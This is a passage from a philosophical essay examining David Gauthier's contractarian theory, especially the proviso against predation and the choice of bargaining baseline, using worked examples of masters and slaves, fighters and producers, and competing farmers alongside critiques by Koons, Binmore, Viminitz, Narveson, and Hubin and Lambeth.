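| One unjust, one narrow or broad | 2 | 3 |
| Neither unjust | 5 | 5 |

A broad player never does worse than a narrow one and sometimes does better. If all three players are narrow, nobody gains or loses by switching alone, so this is still an equilibrium. But even the slightest chance that another player will turn unjust makes it rational to switch.

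A slave who turns down 5.5 because it is unfair is in much the same position as a lone striker. Other slaves may benefit if refusals like hers make masters less inclined to coerce, but she alone bears the loss from refusing.

### Koons's repair

Koons's remedy is to make broad compliance disadvantageous. He defines recursively narrow compliance as a disposition to join an arrangement only if it gives you at least a fair share and everyone else in it has the same disposition. Since this definition refers to itself, he builds it up in stages. The first stage is ordinary narrow compliance. At the second, you also refuse to deal with anyone who is not narrowly compliant. At the third, you deal only with people who have reached the second stage, and so on without end. If everyone stopped at the second stage, free riding would return, because a person who turned down unfair deals but still traded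 with broad compliers would benefit from others' refusal to trade with broad compliers without giving up any partners of her own.

In the three-person game, a player who turns broad when the other two are recursively narrow now drops from 5 to 0, because neither will deal with her. A fully just society is therefore stable. But in the game's three other stable outcomes, one broad player gets 1 and two unjust players get 4 each. If that broad player became just on her own, she would get nothing. Koons has shown how a just society could sustain itself, but not how one would emerge from a society of masters and slaves.

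His repair does give Gauthier a way to put pressure on the master. A neighbour who gets a fair price from the master has no complaint about his own share, so he can trade with the master and still be narrowly compliant in the ordinary sense. A recursively narrow neighbour has to refuse, because the master is not recursively narrow himself. Once such refusals reduce the master's payoff by more than 1, coercion brings him less than 6, and he does better to free the slave on Gauthier's terms. But his neighbours would need to know how he treats his slaves, whom his other partners deal with, and whom those people deal with in turn. They would also lose some profitable trade in the meantime.

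### Stability does not select a baseline

Koons thinks Gauthier cannot simply assume that "fair" means fair from a predation-free baseline. People could build some other standard of fairness into recursively narrow compliance, and it would be just as stable once everyone had adopted it. Choosing a standard is like choosing which side of the road to drive on, except that people care which one is chosen. Koons adds that a society tends to keep the standard it already has, however arbitrary. A standard that favors the masters could therefore persist.

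One argument for Gauthier's baseline is that it avoids waste. If a baseline credits people with what they can take, they have a reason to prey on one another and must spend more on defence. In Koons's illustration, two people get 3 each if neither preys on the other. If the baseline rewards predation, someone who preys alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 1, so both prey and end up with 2 each. If the baseline ignores predation, neither can gain by it, so they keep their 3 each. Since everyone prefers 3 to 2, it seems that rational people would adopt the baseline that ignores predation.

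Against this argument, Koons points out that people could base the bargain on how each would do in a fight, given their native abilities and weaknesses, without holding the fight or counting anything they had spent preparing for it. If the weaver's success at raiding came from native talent alone, she would get credit for 36 rather than 30 without ever having raided anyone. Nobody would waste effort on raids or guards, and she would still finish with 60 to the potter's 40. The wastefulness of predation is a reason not to reward actual predation, but it is not enough to justify Gauthier's baseline.

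The weaver might still have to take other people into account. Koons imagines a strong but unproductive woman and two weaker people who produce more. If her demands would leave them worse off than they would be without her, they can join forces and kill or confine her. Koons thinks this possibility limits what anyone can claim but does not change the baseline. He also expects the choice of baseline to matter less as a society grows, because each person's share comes closer to what she adds to the total.

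But people can also form coalitions to dominate others. In another of Koons's examples, three people who bargain separately get 2 each, but if two of them first commit to acting as a bloc, they get 3 each and leave the third with 1.5. A ruling group may have to restrict what outsiders say and whom they associate with, to stop them from forming a rival coalition. Koons notes that such oppression burdens the rulers too, which gives them some reason to relax it, but they may still do better than they would on equal terms.

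### A bargain that nobody made

The master has another complaint about being offered only 6. He and the slave might have agreed on 6 for him and 7 for the slave if they had met as independent people who could make 4 and 5 on their own, but they never met that way. Perhaps he inherited his slaves. He has never had only 4 to bargain with, and he may wonder why it matters what he would have agreed to in that position.

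People do not ordinarily owe something just because they would have agreed to it. Suppose a farmer would have joined a fire insurance pool last spring if one had existed. When a neighbour's barn burns down in the autumn, he does not owe a contribution to a pool that never protected him. He would also have agreed to many foolish things if someone had paid him enough. Gauthier therefore has to explain what is special about the bargain people would make from a position free of predation.

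Carroll (2006), in *On Scepticism, Neutrality and the Social Contract*, suggests that we can recommend the outcome of a hypothetical bargain to real people only if they are reasonably rational and the hypothetical position reflects the conditions of their world accurately enough. Gauthier's baseline leaves out the guards, which are the most important fact about the master's bargaining position. If accuracy is what matters, the master seems to have more reason to accept a bargain made from Buchanan's baseline.

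Appealing to dispositions does not remove the difficulty. Even someone who had good reason to become disposed to keep fair bargains can ask why he should act on that disposition when doing so leaves him worse off. The master never acquired the disposition at all. If his neighbours will trade only with people who have it, he has a reason to acquire it now, but that reason comes from what they will actually do, not from a bargain he might have made.

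*Morals by Agreement* contains another argument for the proviso, from the standpoint of an ideal actor who wants to do as well as possible but does not know which person in society she is. As Lehning explains, she must forbid people from taking advantage of one another, because she cannot choose a rule that would let her benefit only at others' expense. This argument would give the master a reason to accept the proviso if he did not know whether he was a master or a slave, but he does know.

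The slave's reason for leaving does not depend on any hypothetical agreement, because she can actually get 5 by leaving and only 3.5 by staying. But this comparison only ensures that she gets at least 5. To justify the other 2 that she would receive on Gauthier's terms, he has to rely on the hypothetical bargain.

### What Gauthier changed in 2013

Gauthier replied to this objection in *Twenty-Five On* (2013), an article written 25 years after the book. He argued that although we cannot hold the bargaining session, living by the principles it would have produced brings society as close as possible to a voluntary association. This explains why one hypothetical bargain might matter more than others. Each person can use it to ask whether she would have joined her society on its present terms, and a slave would not have. Someone who wants to live in a voluntary association would find this a good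 reason to accept the proviso. But the master in the parable wants only to do well for himself, and the reply does not explain why he should give up 1 for an association he has no wish to join.

The article also changed the theory's account of rationality, from constrained maximization to what Gauthier called Pareto optimization (Neill, 2017, *The Gauthier Contract*). An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. In the 1986 theory, rational people aim at their own greatest utility but accept constraints to secure the benefits of cooperation. In the 2013 version, they take their reasons for acting from what would be both fair and Pareto-optimal, provided that others do the same. As Neill interprets them, they treat each other as negotiating equals, so nobody's benefits depend on his capacity to make threats. The 1986 theory used the proviso to keep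 that sort of advantage out of the bargain, by restricting what people could bring to it. The revised theory seems to exclude it at least partly through its description of a rational cooperator.

The change does not determine which baseline to use. The master and slave produce 13 without guards, and every way of dividing the whole 13 is Pareto-optimal, including 9.5 and 3.5. To choose among these divisions, Gauthier compares the proportion of the possible gain that each person receives. Equal proportions again give 9.5 and 3.5 if we measure gains from 7 and 1, but 6 and 7 if we measure gains from 4 and 5. Gauthier still has to exclude the coerced baseline, either with the proviso or by requiring the parties to meet as equals.

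If Gauthier relies on the parties meeting as equals, he faces an objection that Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, had already made to his earlier work. She argues that assuming bargainers pursue mutual advantage gives them equal bargaining power. The theory then assumes Gauthier's moral standards instead of deriving them. The master would count as fully rational only if he had stopped treating his guards as a bargaining asset before the talks began, which is what Gauthier was trying to give him a reason to do.

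## Two producers, one the better fighter: whether threats count

The master in the slave parable has already used force and is being asked to give up what it brings him. In a different case, two people have not yet done anything to each other. Working apart, one makes 4 widgets and the other makes 2. Together they would make 10. The less productive one is the better fighter, and if they fought, he would end up with 1 widget and the more productive one with none.

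If the bargain starts from what each makes alone, the surplus is 4 widgets, and an equal split gives the producer 6 and the fighter 4. If it starts from what each would have after a fight, the surplus is 9, and the producer gets 4.5 and the fighter 5.5. The fighter therefore gains 1.5 widgets if his skill at fighting counts, even though no fight takes place, and he gets more than a partner who is twice as productive.

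### Never meeting and failing to agree

In *Getting the Baseline Right*, Viminitz (2016) writes that he and his fellow contractarians think it irrational to comply with a division that makes you worse off. They disagree about what to compare it with. Gauthier uses the absence test, which compares how you fare under the division with how you would have fared if the two of you had never met. Viminitz thinks the comparison should be with how you will fare if you have met and fail to agree.

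He adds that the difference can be a matter of life and death. Suppose the fighter offers the producer 3.5 widgets and will attack if she refuses. She would have had 4 if they had never met, so the offer makes her worse off by Gauthier's comparison but better off by Viminitz's, which uses her real alternative of 0. Gauthier could tell her only to acquiesce, because his comparison gives her a ground for treating the terms as less than binding. Viminitz's comparison gives her no such ground.

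Gauthier also treats two kinds of ability differently in his comparison. The producer's skill raises her baseline to 4, although she may have done nothing to deserve that skill, while the fighter's skill does not raise his. The fighter, who cares only about his own interests, can object that he has no reason to count one skill and not the other. If Gauthier's only reply is that fighting is a worse way to get widgets than making them, he is relying on a moral intuition, which a contractarian is not entitled to do at this stage.

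Gauthier can describe the difference without using moral terms. The producer's skill would feed her on an empty island, where the fighter's would be useless, and her skill adds to the 10 widgets while his only affects who gets them. But the fighter isn't on an empty island, and he can accept this description and still ask why it should settle the terms. Harman (1988) makes a related point in *Rationality in Agreement*. He considers the title *Morals by Agreement* potentially misleading, since he reads Gauthier as holding that certain principles of impartiality come before any actual agreement. If so, those principles need separate support.

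### What a threat is worth

The fighter would rather not fight, since he makes 2 widgets if the two go their separate ways and would have only 1 after a fight. Under Nash's 1953 scheme he should threaten to fight anyway, because the producer would lose 4 widgets in a fight and he would lose only 1. When the total is fixed and the two split the gains from agreement equally, a threat is worth half the difference between what the other party would lose if it were carried out and what the person making it would lose, which here is 1.5 widgets.

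The producer may have a threat too. If she could burn the one widget he would carry away from the fight, both would end with nothing, and an equal split from there would give them 5 each. That is half a widget more for her than she would get without the threat. Together, the two parties' best threats move the baseline from 4 and 2 to 0 and 0, an outcome neither would choose for its own sake.

Nash assumes that the parties have to carry out their threats if the talks fail. Viminitz's baseline is what would actually happen, so it matches Nash's only if the fighter would fight. We can't tell from the widget numbers alone whether he would. If the two live so close together that they would fight whatever they preferred, 0 and 1 is a forecast. If the fighter could walk away and make his 2 widgets in peace, 0 and 1 is what he threatens, and the other producer can ask whether he means it.

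### Whether the fighter would carry out his threat

Gauthier thought he would not. Binmore quotes page 200 of *Morals by Agreement*, where Gauthier says that two bargainers, Ann and Adam, would never choose their most effective threat strategies and so cannot credibly threaten with them. Gauthier concludes that such strategies "prove to be idle".

Binmore replies that a threat can affect a bargain even if nobody carries it out. Rational bargainers always reach agreement in Nash's model, but what they agree on depends on what would happen if they did not. If Gauthier's argument were valid, he says, game theorists would have to abandon subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's plan must be his best choice at every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches. This is a good reply to someone who dismisses threats because they are hypothetical. It does not justify counting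 the threat of a fighter who would back down if the producer refused him, since his plan would not be subgame-perfect.

The fighter could deal with this by precommitting to fight if she refuses. Gauthier can hardly deny that rational people can do such things, because his own theory depends on people who acquire a disposition to keep agreements and then act on it even when they could gain by cheating.

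Gauthier had already applied the same reasoning to threats. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, lists him among those who think that if a threat is justified, carrying it out needs no separate justification. For Gauthier, the threat is justified because making it is rational. Parfit (2001) explains in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* that Gauthier argued that an intention to retaliate might protect a country from nuclear attack, and that the country's leaders could not form this intention if they thought retaliation irrational. Gauthier concluded that retaliation could be rational, though he conceded that it would be pointless and suicidal. It would seem much easier to show that a fighter is rational to carry out a threat when doing so loses him only one widget.

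Parfit holds that a disposition can be worth having even if acting on it would be irrational. In his main example, two people live on a desert island, and neither can hide his intentions. One becomes disposed to carry out his threats and plans to enslave the other by threatening to set off a bomb. The other protects himself by becoming disposed to ignore threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier once accepted that it would be rational to refuse to hand over the coconut and die, because it had been rational to acquire the disposition to ignore threats.

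Gauthier later held that people need not stick to a disposition once they know that acquiring it has made their lives go worse. Parfit replies by supposing that the disposition had earlier saved the man's life. Acquiring it would then have made his life go better overall, so on the revised view he should still refuse, even if a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Gauthier could avoid this by requiring a disposition to be beneficial at the time one acts on it. But then he would lose much of his argument for keeping agreements, because being trustworthy helps people while they are negotiating and may be only a disadvantage once they have to perform.

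Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, tries to justify keeping agreements without also having to justify carrying out threats. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's in a fortnight. Each would do better if they harvested together, but the first farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so once his neighbour has helped him, he gains nothing by returning the help. The neighbour will help only if the farmer sincerely assures him that he will return it, and the farmer cannot sincerely promise to do something he believes he will have sufficient reason not to do. Gauthier therefore asks the farmer to assess the whole course of action of giving the assurance, receiving help and returning it. This is better for him than harvesting alone, and it remains better even when his turn comes to help.

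Carrying out a failed threat has no such advantage. If the fighter had made no threat, he could have had 4 widgets on Gauthier's terms, or 2 by himself. If he makes a threat, the other producer refuses, and he then fights, he ends up with 1. Carrying out the threat would leave him worse off than if he had never made it, whereas the farmer who returns help is better off than if he had never promised to. By 1994 Gauthier held that it is rational to honour assurances but not to carry out failed threats. This is a better argument than the one in his book, since it allows for precommitment and still distinguishes the fighter from the farmer.

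### Whether everyone does better without threats

Gauthier's other reason for excluding threats is that they make everybody worse off. Fighting leaves the two producers with 1 widget between them, while they would have 6 if they stayed apart. Rational people should therefore be glad to give up threats if others do too.

This is true of a threat that someone carries out. When a threat succeeds, though, the pair still make 10 widgets and the fighter gets 5.5 of them instead of 4. He would give up threats for the sake of his own interests only if they were likely enough to go wrong. Let p be the chance that talks under threat end in a fight, and suppose that talks without threats always succeed. The fighter can then expect

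5.5(1 − p) + 1p = 5.5 − 4.5p

widgets if he threatens and 4 if he does not. He does better by threatening as long as p is less than one in three. The producer is better off without threats whatever the risk is, because she gets 6 instead of at most 4.5.

Gauthier's ideal actor, who does not know which person she is, would also exclude threats here. She could expect 5 widgets from a successful bargain whether or not threats counted, and a ban would spare her the fights. But the fighter, like the master, knows who he is, so her reasoning does not apply to him.

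Gauthier can still say that the producer should not wait for the fighter to give up threats, because she can commit herself to refusing any offer influenced by them. If the fighter sees that she will turn down 4.5 widgets however hard he threatens, threatening gains him nothing, and he does best to settle for his 4. Narrow compliance is roughly this kind of commitment.

But the fighter can make the same move. He can commit to refusing every clean offer, which he defines as any offer that gives him less than 5.5. If the producer sees that he will turn down 4, she does best to settle for 4.5, since she would make only 4 on her own and would have nothing after a fight. If both have committed, they make no deal. Gauthier has to explain why her commitment is rational and his is not. It isn't enough to point out that she would do better by committing first, because so would he.

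Committing first would be worth far more than 1.5 widgets. Binmore describes a bargain in which Adam makes a binding demand and Eve can only accept what is left or refuse. If she cares only about her own payoff, she accepts anything better than the status quo, so he gets practically everything. If the widget-makers' alternative is a fight, a fighter who commits first can take nearly all 10 widgets, and a producer who commits first can take nearly 9. Gauthier's split of 6 and 4 is one of many between these extremes.

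The harvest argument does not favour the producer either. Suppose she announces that she will accept nothing below 6, and the fighter offers her 4.5 anyway. If she walks away she makes 4 at best, whereas she would have had 4.5 if she had never made the announcement. Her refusal is also a threat that has failed, and by the 1994 test she should not carry it out. She might say that a reputation for refusing such offers will bring her better ones from other people, but a reputation for fighting could do the same for the fighter.

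They lose different amounts by refusing, which might matter. If failing to agree only means that they go their separate ways, she loses half a widget by refusing 4.5 and he loses 2 by refusing 4. She then loses less by keeping her commitment, so he has more reason to believe it. If failing to agree means a fight, however, she loses 4.5 by refusing and he loses only 3. Her commitment is more believable than his only if she no longer has to fear him, which is what the commitment was supposed to achieve.

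### What happens while they disagree

Binmore avoids this contest by allowing neither party to make binding commitments. "To announce a commitment is not to make a commitment", he writes, and he follows the economist Thomas Schelling in holding that a commitment needs a mechanism to enforce it. A theorist who assumes such a mechanism without explaining it gives the bargainers a power they may not have. Threats can still matter, but the theorist has to show why someone would want to carry them out when the time came.

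The model that he takes as central to the subject is one that Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982. Two people take turns to propose a division until one of them accepts, and both would rather have their share sooner. Imagine that they are dividing 10 widgets, have nothing in the meantime, and value a widget one round later at nine tenths of a widget now. The person proposing has to offer just enough to make the other indifferent between accepting now and making the next proposal. If a proposer can expect x, the other person must therefore get 0.9x, and

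x + 0.9x = 10,

so the proposer gets about 5.26 and the other about 4.74. The advantage of going first shrinks as the time between offers shrinks, and in the limit they get 5 each. No one has committed himself to anything. Each accepts because waiting would not bring him more.

If the two producers are getting something while they argue, that is their baseline, like what each side gets during the strike in Binmore's wage dispute. The widget case could have at least three such baselines.

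| While they disagree, they | Producer has meanwhile | Fighter has meanwhile | Producer ends with | Fighter ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work apart in peace | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Stand idle | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Fight | 0 | 1 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

Being able to leave the talks for good only sets a minimum on what the producer gets, as the outside job does for the striker. If she could leave and live on 4 widgets, her terms would not improve in any of the three rows, because she already gets more than 4. Being able to leave would help her if she were more impatient. In Rubinstein's model the more impatient party has less bargaining power, so if she discounted the future at twice the fighter's rate, she would get a third of the surplus. With the fight as the starting point, she would end up with 3 widgets. Being able to leave would raise her share to 4 and reduce the fighter's to 6, provided that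 he did not come after her.

Mainstream bargaining theory therefore gives Gauthier his division if and only if the two work peacefully while they disagree. How they would have fared if they had never met matters only where those amounts match what they make during the talks or could make by leaving. This supports Viminitz's choice of comparison, but it does not by itself make the fight the baseline, because the fighter loses a widget for as long as he fights instead of working alone. He might fight for a while if he expected the producer to give in, as workers go without wages during a strike. If she expects him to tire first, she will hold out, and we would need to know more about them to say which expectation is right.

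Binmore's position is also awkward for Gauthier because it counts against constrained maximization. Binmore doubts Nash's threats because they assume commitments that nothing enforces, which brings him to part of Gauthier's conclusion, but he rejects constrained maximization for the same reason. He thinks that without enforcement, people can make only agreements that each party will want to keep when the time comes. He sides with Hume, who asked what use a theory of morals could be unless its duties were in each person's true interest. Gauthier opens his book with Hume's remark in order to deny it. If people can bind themselves without outside enforcement, the fighter can bind himself to fight. If they can't, his threats lose much of their force, but so do the producer's refusal and the disposition to keep agreements at a loss.

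### Laying down arms before starting work

Even if the baseline is what would happen without an agreement, the better fighter may not be able to use his fighting ability to get a larger share. Perhaps people must visibly give up the option of violence before they can work together. The weaker fighter cannot concentrate on her work if he might seize everything as soon as it is finished, and he has the same worry if she could stab him in his sleep. On this view, they exclude violence because they want the 10 widgets, and they don't first have to believe it is wrong.

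Gauthier's terms could then return once the better fighter disarms. Suppose they agree on 4.5 widgets for her and 5.5 for him, and he throws his weapons into the sea. If she then reopens the negotiation, they will work separately and in peace while they negotiate, so she can expect to get 6. He may foresee this and still disarm, because his remaining 4 widgets are more than he could get by fighting or by working alone.

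But he would do better to ask for payment first. Binmore discusses a firm whose workers and managers want to replace inefficient practices but do not trust each other. Each side gives up its privileges gradually, and if the talks break down halfway, neither can recover the old arrangements. Each step therefore changes the baseline for any later negotiation. Binmore shows that the original terms will survive only if the two sides move in a straight line from where they started to where they want to finish. For widgets split equally, this means both must gain the same amount at every step.

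If the fighter simply disarms, the producer goes from 0 to 4 widgets and he goes from 1 to 2. To make their gains equal, she has to give him 1.5 widgets as he disarms. She then has 2.5 and he has 3.5, so each is 2.5 better off than in a fight. Splitting the remaining surplus equally brings them to 4.5 and 5.5. The fighter still gets the full value of his threat, even though they renounced violence before starting work.

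The argument from disarmament therefore needs something to stop the fighter from charging the producer for disarming. It might be enough that she has nothing to pay him with until they have worked together, and that he cannot trust her to pay afterwards. The argument also needs disarmament to be visible and hard to reverse. He can throw away a spear in front of witnesses, but if his advantage is strength, he may have to put himself partly in her power instead, for example by sleeping under her roof or letting her keep the tools they both depend on.

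### Agreeing on the proviso first

The libertarian philosopher Jan Narveson treats the proviso as the first thing people agree on. No principle of impartiality then has to come before agreement, which removes the oddity Harman noticed. The producer and the fighter first promise not to gain by harming each other, which takes them from 0 and 1 to 4 and 2. They then bargain over the workshop and finish with 6 and 4.

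Both of them gain from the promise, even before they consider the workshop, so Narveson can give the fighter a self-interested reason to prefer it to fighting. But he still has to explain why the fighter should make the promise without getting anything in return. The first agreement has a baseline too, and it can't be one that the proviso has already corrected. If they bargain over peace from 0 and 1, peace gives them 5 more widgets in total than fighting. An equal split of that gain leaves them with 2.5 and 3.5, and the producer again gives up 1.5 widgets for peace, so dividing the negotiation into two parts has not changed the outcome.

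The payment is half the difference between what the two would lose by fighting. Here the producer would lose 4 and the fighter 1, so the payment is 1.5. If the producer can burn the fighter's last widget, his loss rises to 2 and the payment falls to 1. If she could also do lasting damage to his fields, so that he would lose as much as she would, neither could demand payment for peace. They would promise to leave each other alone, and the division would be 6 and 4.

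This condition is more exact than the mutual vulnerability that contractarians usually have in mind. Hobbes thought that even the weakest man could kill the strongest, by stealth or with the help of others. Suppose that a fight would kill both the producer and the fighter, and that each values their own life at the same large number of widgets. She would lose her life and 4 widgets, and he would lose his life and 2. She would still have more to lose, so she would pay him 1 widget for peace, and they would end up with 5 each. Being equally able to destroy each other would help the less productive of the two, and the producer would not get the 6 widgets that Gauthier thinks she should have.

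Narveson might reply that a whole society cannot negotiate a separate payment for peace with every strong man in it. A plain ban on predation is easy to state and to recognise, and most people have someone to fear. A fighter might accept the ban without payment if haggling would delay peace for long enough. That is plausible where people are roughly matched, because the payments would be too small to be worth arguing over, but less so where one party has little to fear. If fighting would bring the fighter 5 widgets instead of 1, he would lose by accepting the ban without payment, because he would get only 4 from the workshop.

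## Rival slave owners and competing farmers: whether the test is arbitrary

Gauthier's absence test is meant to settle what counts as predation, but Hubin and Lambeth object that it misclassifies some cases. In one of their examples, an area has two slave owners. The first is horribly cruel, but the second is even worse and would own all the first owner's slaves if the first were not around. The first owner's slaves are therefore better off than they would be in his absence. He lives off their work, but by the absence test he does not worsen their situation, so he does not violate the proviso.

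A rival owner can also change the terms of the bargain. In the numerical version of the slave parable, the slave had 1 under coercion and would have had 5 by herself. If a crueller neighbour would otherwise seize her and leave her with 0, Gauthier has to compare her 1 with 0 instead of 5. The master's coercion then passes the test, and the bargain starts from his 7 and her 1. An equal split of the gains gives him 9.5 and her 3.5, just as it does from Buchanan's baseline. If the two owners were equally cruel, and each would otherwise take the other's slaves, neither would violate the proviso.

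*Morality, Rational Choice, and Semantic Representation* (Gauthier 1988) responds to a case from the political theorist James Fishkin that also involves two people and one victim. At a dinner party, someone forces a guest to choose between being tortured and making a deal with a third person. Gauthier says that the person who forces the choice violates the proviso, but the third person does not violate it by bargaining. If the two colluded, both would violate it. If we judged the two slave owners together, both would fail the test, since the slave would have 5 if neither were there. But the owners are rivals, so Gauthier's remark about collusion does not cover them.

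It would be better to compare her situation with one in which the first owner is absent and everyone else obeys the proviso. To do this, we must first know what the proviso forbids the neighbour to do, and we can avoid circularity by starting with him alone. If he were the only owner, the ordinary absence test would forbid him to enslave her, since without him she would be free. So if the first owner were absent and the neighbour obeyed the proviso, she would have 5, and the first owner does worsen her situation by leaving her with 1. We can then add a third owner and test him against a world in which he is absent and the other two obey, and so on for any number.

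With this repair, the comparison no longer describes what would happen if the master were gone, because the neighbour would in fact seize her. Viminitz, who wanted to compare a deal with the parties' real alternatives, would like the repaired version even less than the original. Hubin and Lambeth's case does not depend on the slave owners. They point out that Nozick has a similar problem and assume for the rest of their argument that someone can solve it.

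### Bounty hunters and punishment

The proviso also seems to forbid too much. Suppose I have injured someone, and she hires a bounty hunter to bring me back for punishment. His fee exceeds his expenses, so he is better off than he would be if I did not exist. I am worse off than I would be without him, because nobody else would have found me. So he has violated the proviso, although most people would say he has done nothing wrong.

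The victim may violate the proviso herself by punishing me. Her gain is less obvious, since she would not have been injured if I had never existed. But punishing me may deter other people from attacks that she would have suffered even in my absence. If that protection benefits her more than the injury harmed her, she is better off than she would be without me, and I am worse off than I would be without her.

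Hubin and Lambeth consider the reply that Gauthier may mean the proviso as a rule for a world in which everyone complies with it. Nobody in that world has done anything to be punished for, so neither case arises. They think this is probably what he intends, and this reading suits his aim of describing a starting point for a hypothetical bargain. It also supports the repair for the slave owners, which is to ask what would happen if the neighbour complied.

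However, the proviso then cannot serve as a general constraint on what people do in a state of nature, or determine when someone has a right to punish. Gauthier would need a separate rule for people whose rights others have already violated. The slaves in his parable are such people, and so is anyone who wants to use a predation-free baseline to judge a society with a history of theft.

### How long an absence to imagine

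To apply the test to A, we have to imagine A absent, and it is not clear for how long. Hubin and Lambeth argue that both obvious answers fail. If we imagine that A never existed, the test permits a parent to do almost anything to a child. A father who abuses his daughter for a moment's gratification does not worsen her situation, because without him she would never have been born, and her life may still be better than none. The same problem arises with rescuers. If a neighbour pulled you out of a river ten years ago, he can take your farm today and still leave you better off than if he had never lived.

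If we imagine A absent only for the moment, the test becomes too strict. For example, suppose two people who have often helped each other both want the same object, and one of them gets it. The loser would have had it if the winner had been away that day. The winner may also benefit from having had a rival, because beating someone can improve her reputation or security. By this version of the test, she has then taken advantage of the loser, even if she won fairly.

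The length of the absence can even determine whether forced labour counts as predation. Suppose two men live on an island that grows ten units of fruit. The stronger man takes all ten, then beats the weaker man until he grows five more for him in a garden. If the stronger man would have had ten units alone, he has gained five by coercion, and the proviso forbids it. But the island might have grown twenty units with only him on it, perhaps because its plants suffer when two people live there. In that case he has five fewer units than if the other man had never been there, so by the absence test he has not bettered his situation, and the beatings only reduce his loss. He could force the weaker man to grow another five units without violating the proviso.

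The weaker man has done nothing to cause this loss except be on the island. The case also threatens Gauthier's derivation of the right to one's own body and powers, which relied on the claim that anyone who uses another person's powers betters his own situation. That claim is false on this island if we imagine the weaker man gone.

We could avoid the result by imagining the weaker man absent only from the garden. He would still be on the island, so the stronger man would have ten units without the weaker man's forced labour and fifteen with it, and the proviso would forbid the beatings. Gauthier already has to judge each harm separately in the case of the polluted river. If he did the same here, he could also deal with the abusive father and the rescuer who takes your farm. But he would still have no answer to the fair contest, where the interaction itself makes the winner better off and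 the loser worse off.

A related problem affects Gauthier's claim that a neighbour may not return Eve's land to common use. Mack, in *Gauthier on Rights and Economic Rent*, supposes that every landholder except Zelda freely gives their own land back to common use. Zelda keeps her plot but is much worse off than when the others farmed privately. Mack asks whether Gauthier must say that the others had no right to give up their own land.

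Under the absence test, they have not violated the proviso if they gain nothing from Zelda. The difficulty is that, for land, he also compares private holdings with common use. He could drop this second comparison, but Eve's right to her holding depends on it.

### Small losses and great harms

The upstream fisher may kill ten of his neighbour's fish to save himself one, because the proviso ranks people's aims in a strict order. A person may first avoid worsening his own situation, must then avoid worsening anyone else's, and only after that may improve his own as much as he can. Even the smallest loss higher in the order outweighs anything at stake lower down.

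The same order can also demand far too much. Suppose a traveller is dying of thirst and comes to a well that a woman dug. A cup of water would save his life, and she would hardly miss it. If she had never existed, there would be no well and he would die anyway, so going without water leaves him no worse off than he would be in her absence, and the exception for avoiding a loss does not help him. Drinking would make him better off because of her and make her slightly worse off, so the proviso forbids it unless he can compensate her. Since Gauthier works with expected utilities, even a slight risk of a loss to her would be enough to forbid it.

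Hubin and Lambeth do not work out the proportionality requirement they call for. The obvious version would let me impose a loss on you to avoid a loss of my own only if mine would not be much smaller. This would stop the upstream fisher without changing the rest of the theory. It would not help the traveller, who needs permission to gain at someone else's expense. If a gain justified any smaller loss, he could drink, but a master could also keep slaves whenever he gained more than they lost. Gauthier would have to allow small harms for enormous benefits while still forbidding profitable predation. The strict order at least spares him from having to draw a line between the two.

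He would also have to compare one person's gains and losses with another's, which his rule for dividing the surplus avoids.

Requiring compensation gives some of the same results without such a comparison. If the upstream fisher has to replace every fish he kills, he will bury his waste and lose one fish instead of dumping it and replacing ten. The traveller can drink now and compensate the owner later. Someone who has to compensate fully for the harm he does has no reason to do much harm to avoid a small loss. But this works only if he is able to compensate his victim and the victim is still alive.

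### Experiences and preferences

The test also depends on what makes a person better or worse off. If only experiences count, the doctor who secretly puts people's bodies to work at night does not worsen their situation, because his drug leaves them as rested as sleep would. Hubin and Lambeth expect Gauthier to reply that utility measures how far people get what they prefer, whether or not they know about it. On this view, the doctor worsens his victims' situation because they would prefer that he leave their bodies alone.

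This reply does not help the children of a father whom Hubin and Lambeth call Manny. He would never frustrate his children's preferences for his own benefit, but he stunts their intellectual and social development while they are young and uses psychological and neurological techniques to make them want only to serve him. They spend their lives doing so, and when he dies they have nothing left to live for. He does not violate the proviso, because their preferences are better satisfied in his presence than they would be in his absence.

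We might judge the children's lives by the preferences they would have had if Manny had not interfered. But every upbringing shapes what a child wants, so we would need a way to tell a normal upbringing from Manny's. One solution would be to define what is good for a child independently of what the child ends up wanting. Hubin (1991) observes in *Non-tuism* that Gauthier has no account of well-being distinct from the satisfaction of preferences.

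Counting preferences also gives people claims they do not seem to have. Suppose a now-extinct religious sect regarded obsidian as sacred and strongly preferred that nobody ever use it for worldly purposes. A man who enjoys flouting religious customs makes an obsidian arrowhead. He gains by frustrating the sect's preference, so he seems to violate the proviso.

Counting only the preferences of people who are still alive would not help in the case of Ellen and Todd. Ellen wants to take up bodybuilding mainly because her former partner Todd hates the idea. He has left on an interstellar voyage and will never return, and she has no way to let him know. She gains by frustrating his preference, yet Hubin and Lambeth think she plainly has a right to do as she likes with her own body. Counting only effects on people's lives would leave Ellen free to train, but it would also allow the doctor to use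 his patients.

### The two farmers

None of these repairs helps with Hubin and Lambeth's most important case. Old McDonald farms one end of a valley successfully. Young McDougal moves into the other end and turns out to be a poor farmer. Both are competitive. Each would most like to be the better of two farmers, then to be the only farmer in the valley, and would least like a neighbour to outdo him. The numbers here are made up but fit this ranking.

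| | McDonald | McDougal |
|---|---|---|
| Alone in the valley | 10 | 5 |
| Both farm as well as they can | 12 | 3 |
| McDonald holds back to match McDougal | 6 | 5 |

If McDonald farms as well as he can, he has 12 and McDougal has 3. Alone, McDonald would have 10 and McDougal would have 5. McDonald's extra satisfaction comes from outdoing McDougal, so McDougal's loss is not just a side effect of his gain. McDonald therefore violates the proviso under the gain wording. The necessity wording would let him refuse to hold back, since holding back would leave him worse off than he would be alone. But he hasn't taken advantage of anyone, because he has worked his own land with his own hands.

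Suppose McDonald obeys the proviso and holds back, then offers McDougal some grain for permission to farm fully. Let each unit of grain be worth 1 to both men, and let their pride depend on what they grow, not on what they keep. Together they have 11 while McDonald holds back, and would have 15 if he farmed fully. Splitting the surplus of 4 equally gives McDonald 8 and McDougal 7, so McDonald pays 4 units of grain. He is better off than when he was holding back, but worse off than if he had simply farmed fully or had the valley to himself. McDougal has 2 more than he would have had alone, because farming badly and minding being beaten give him bargaining power.

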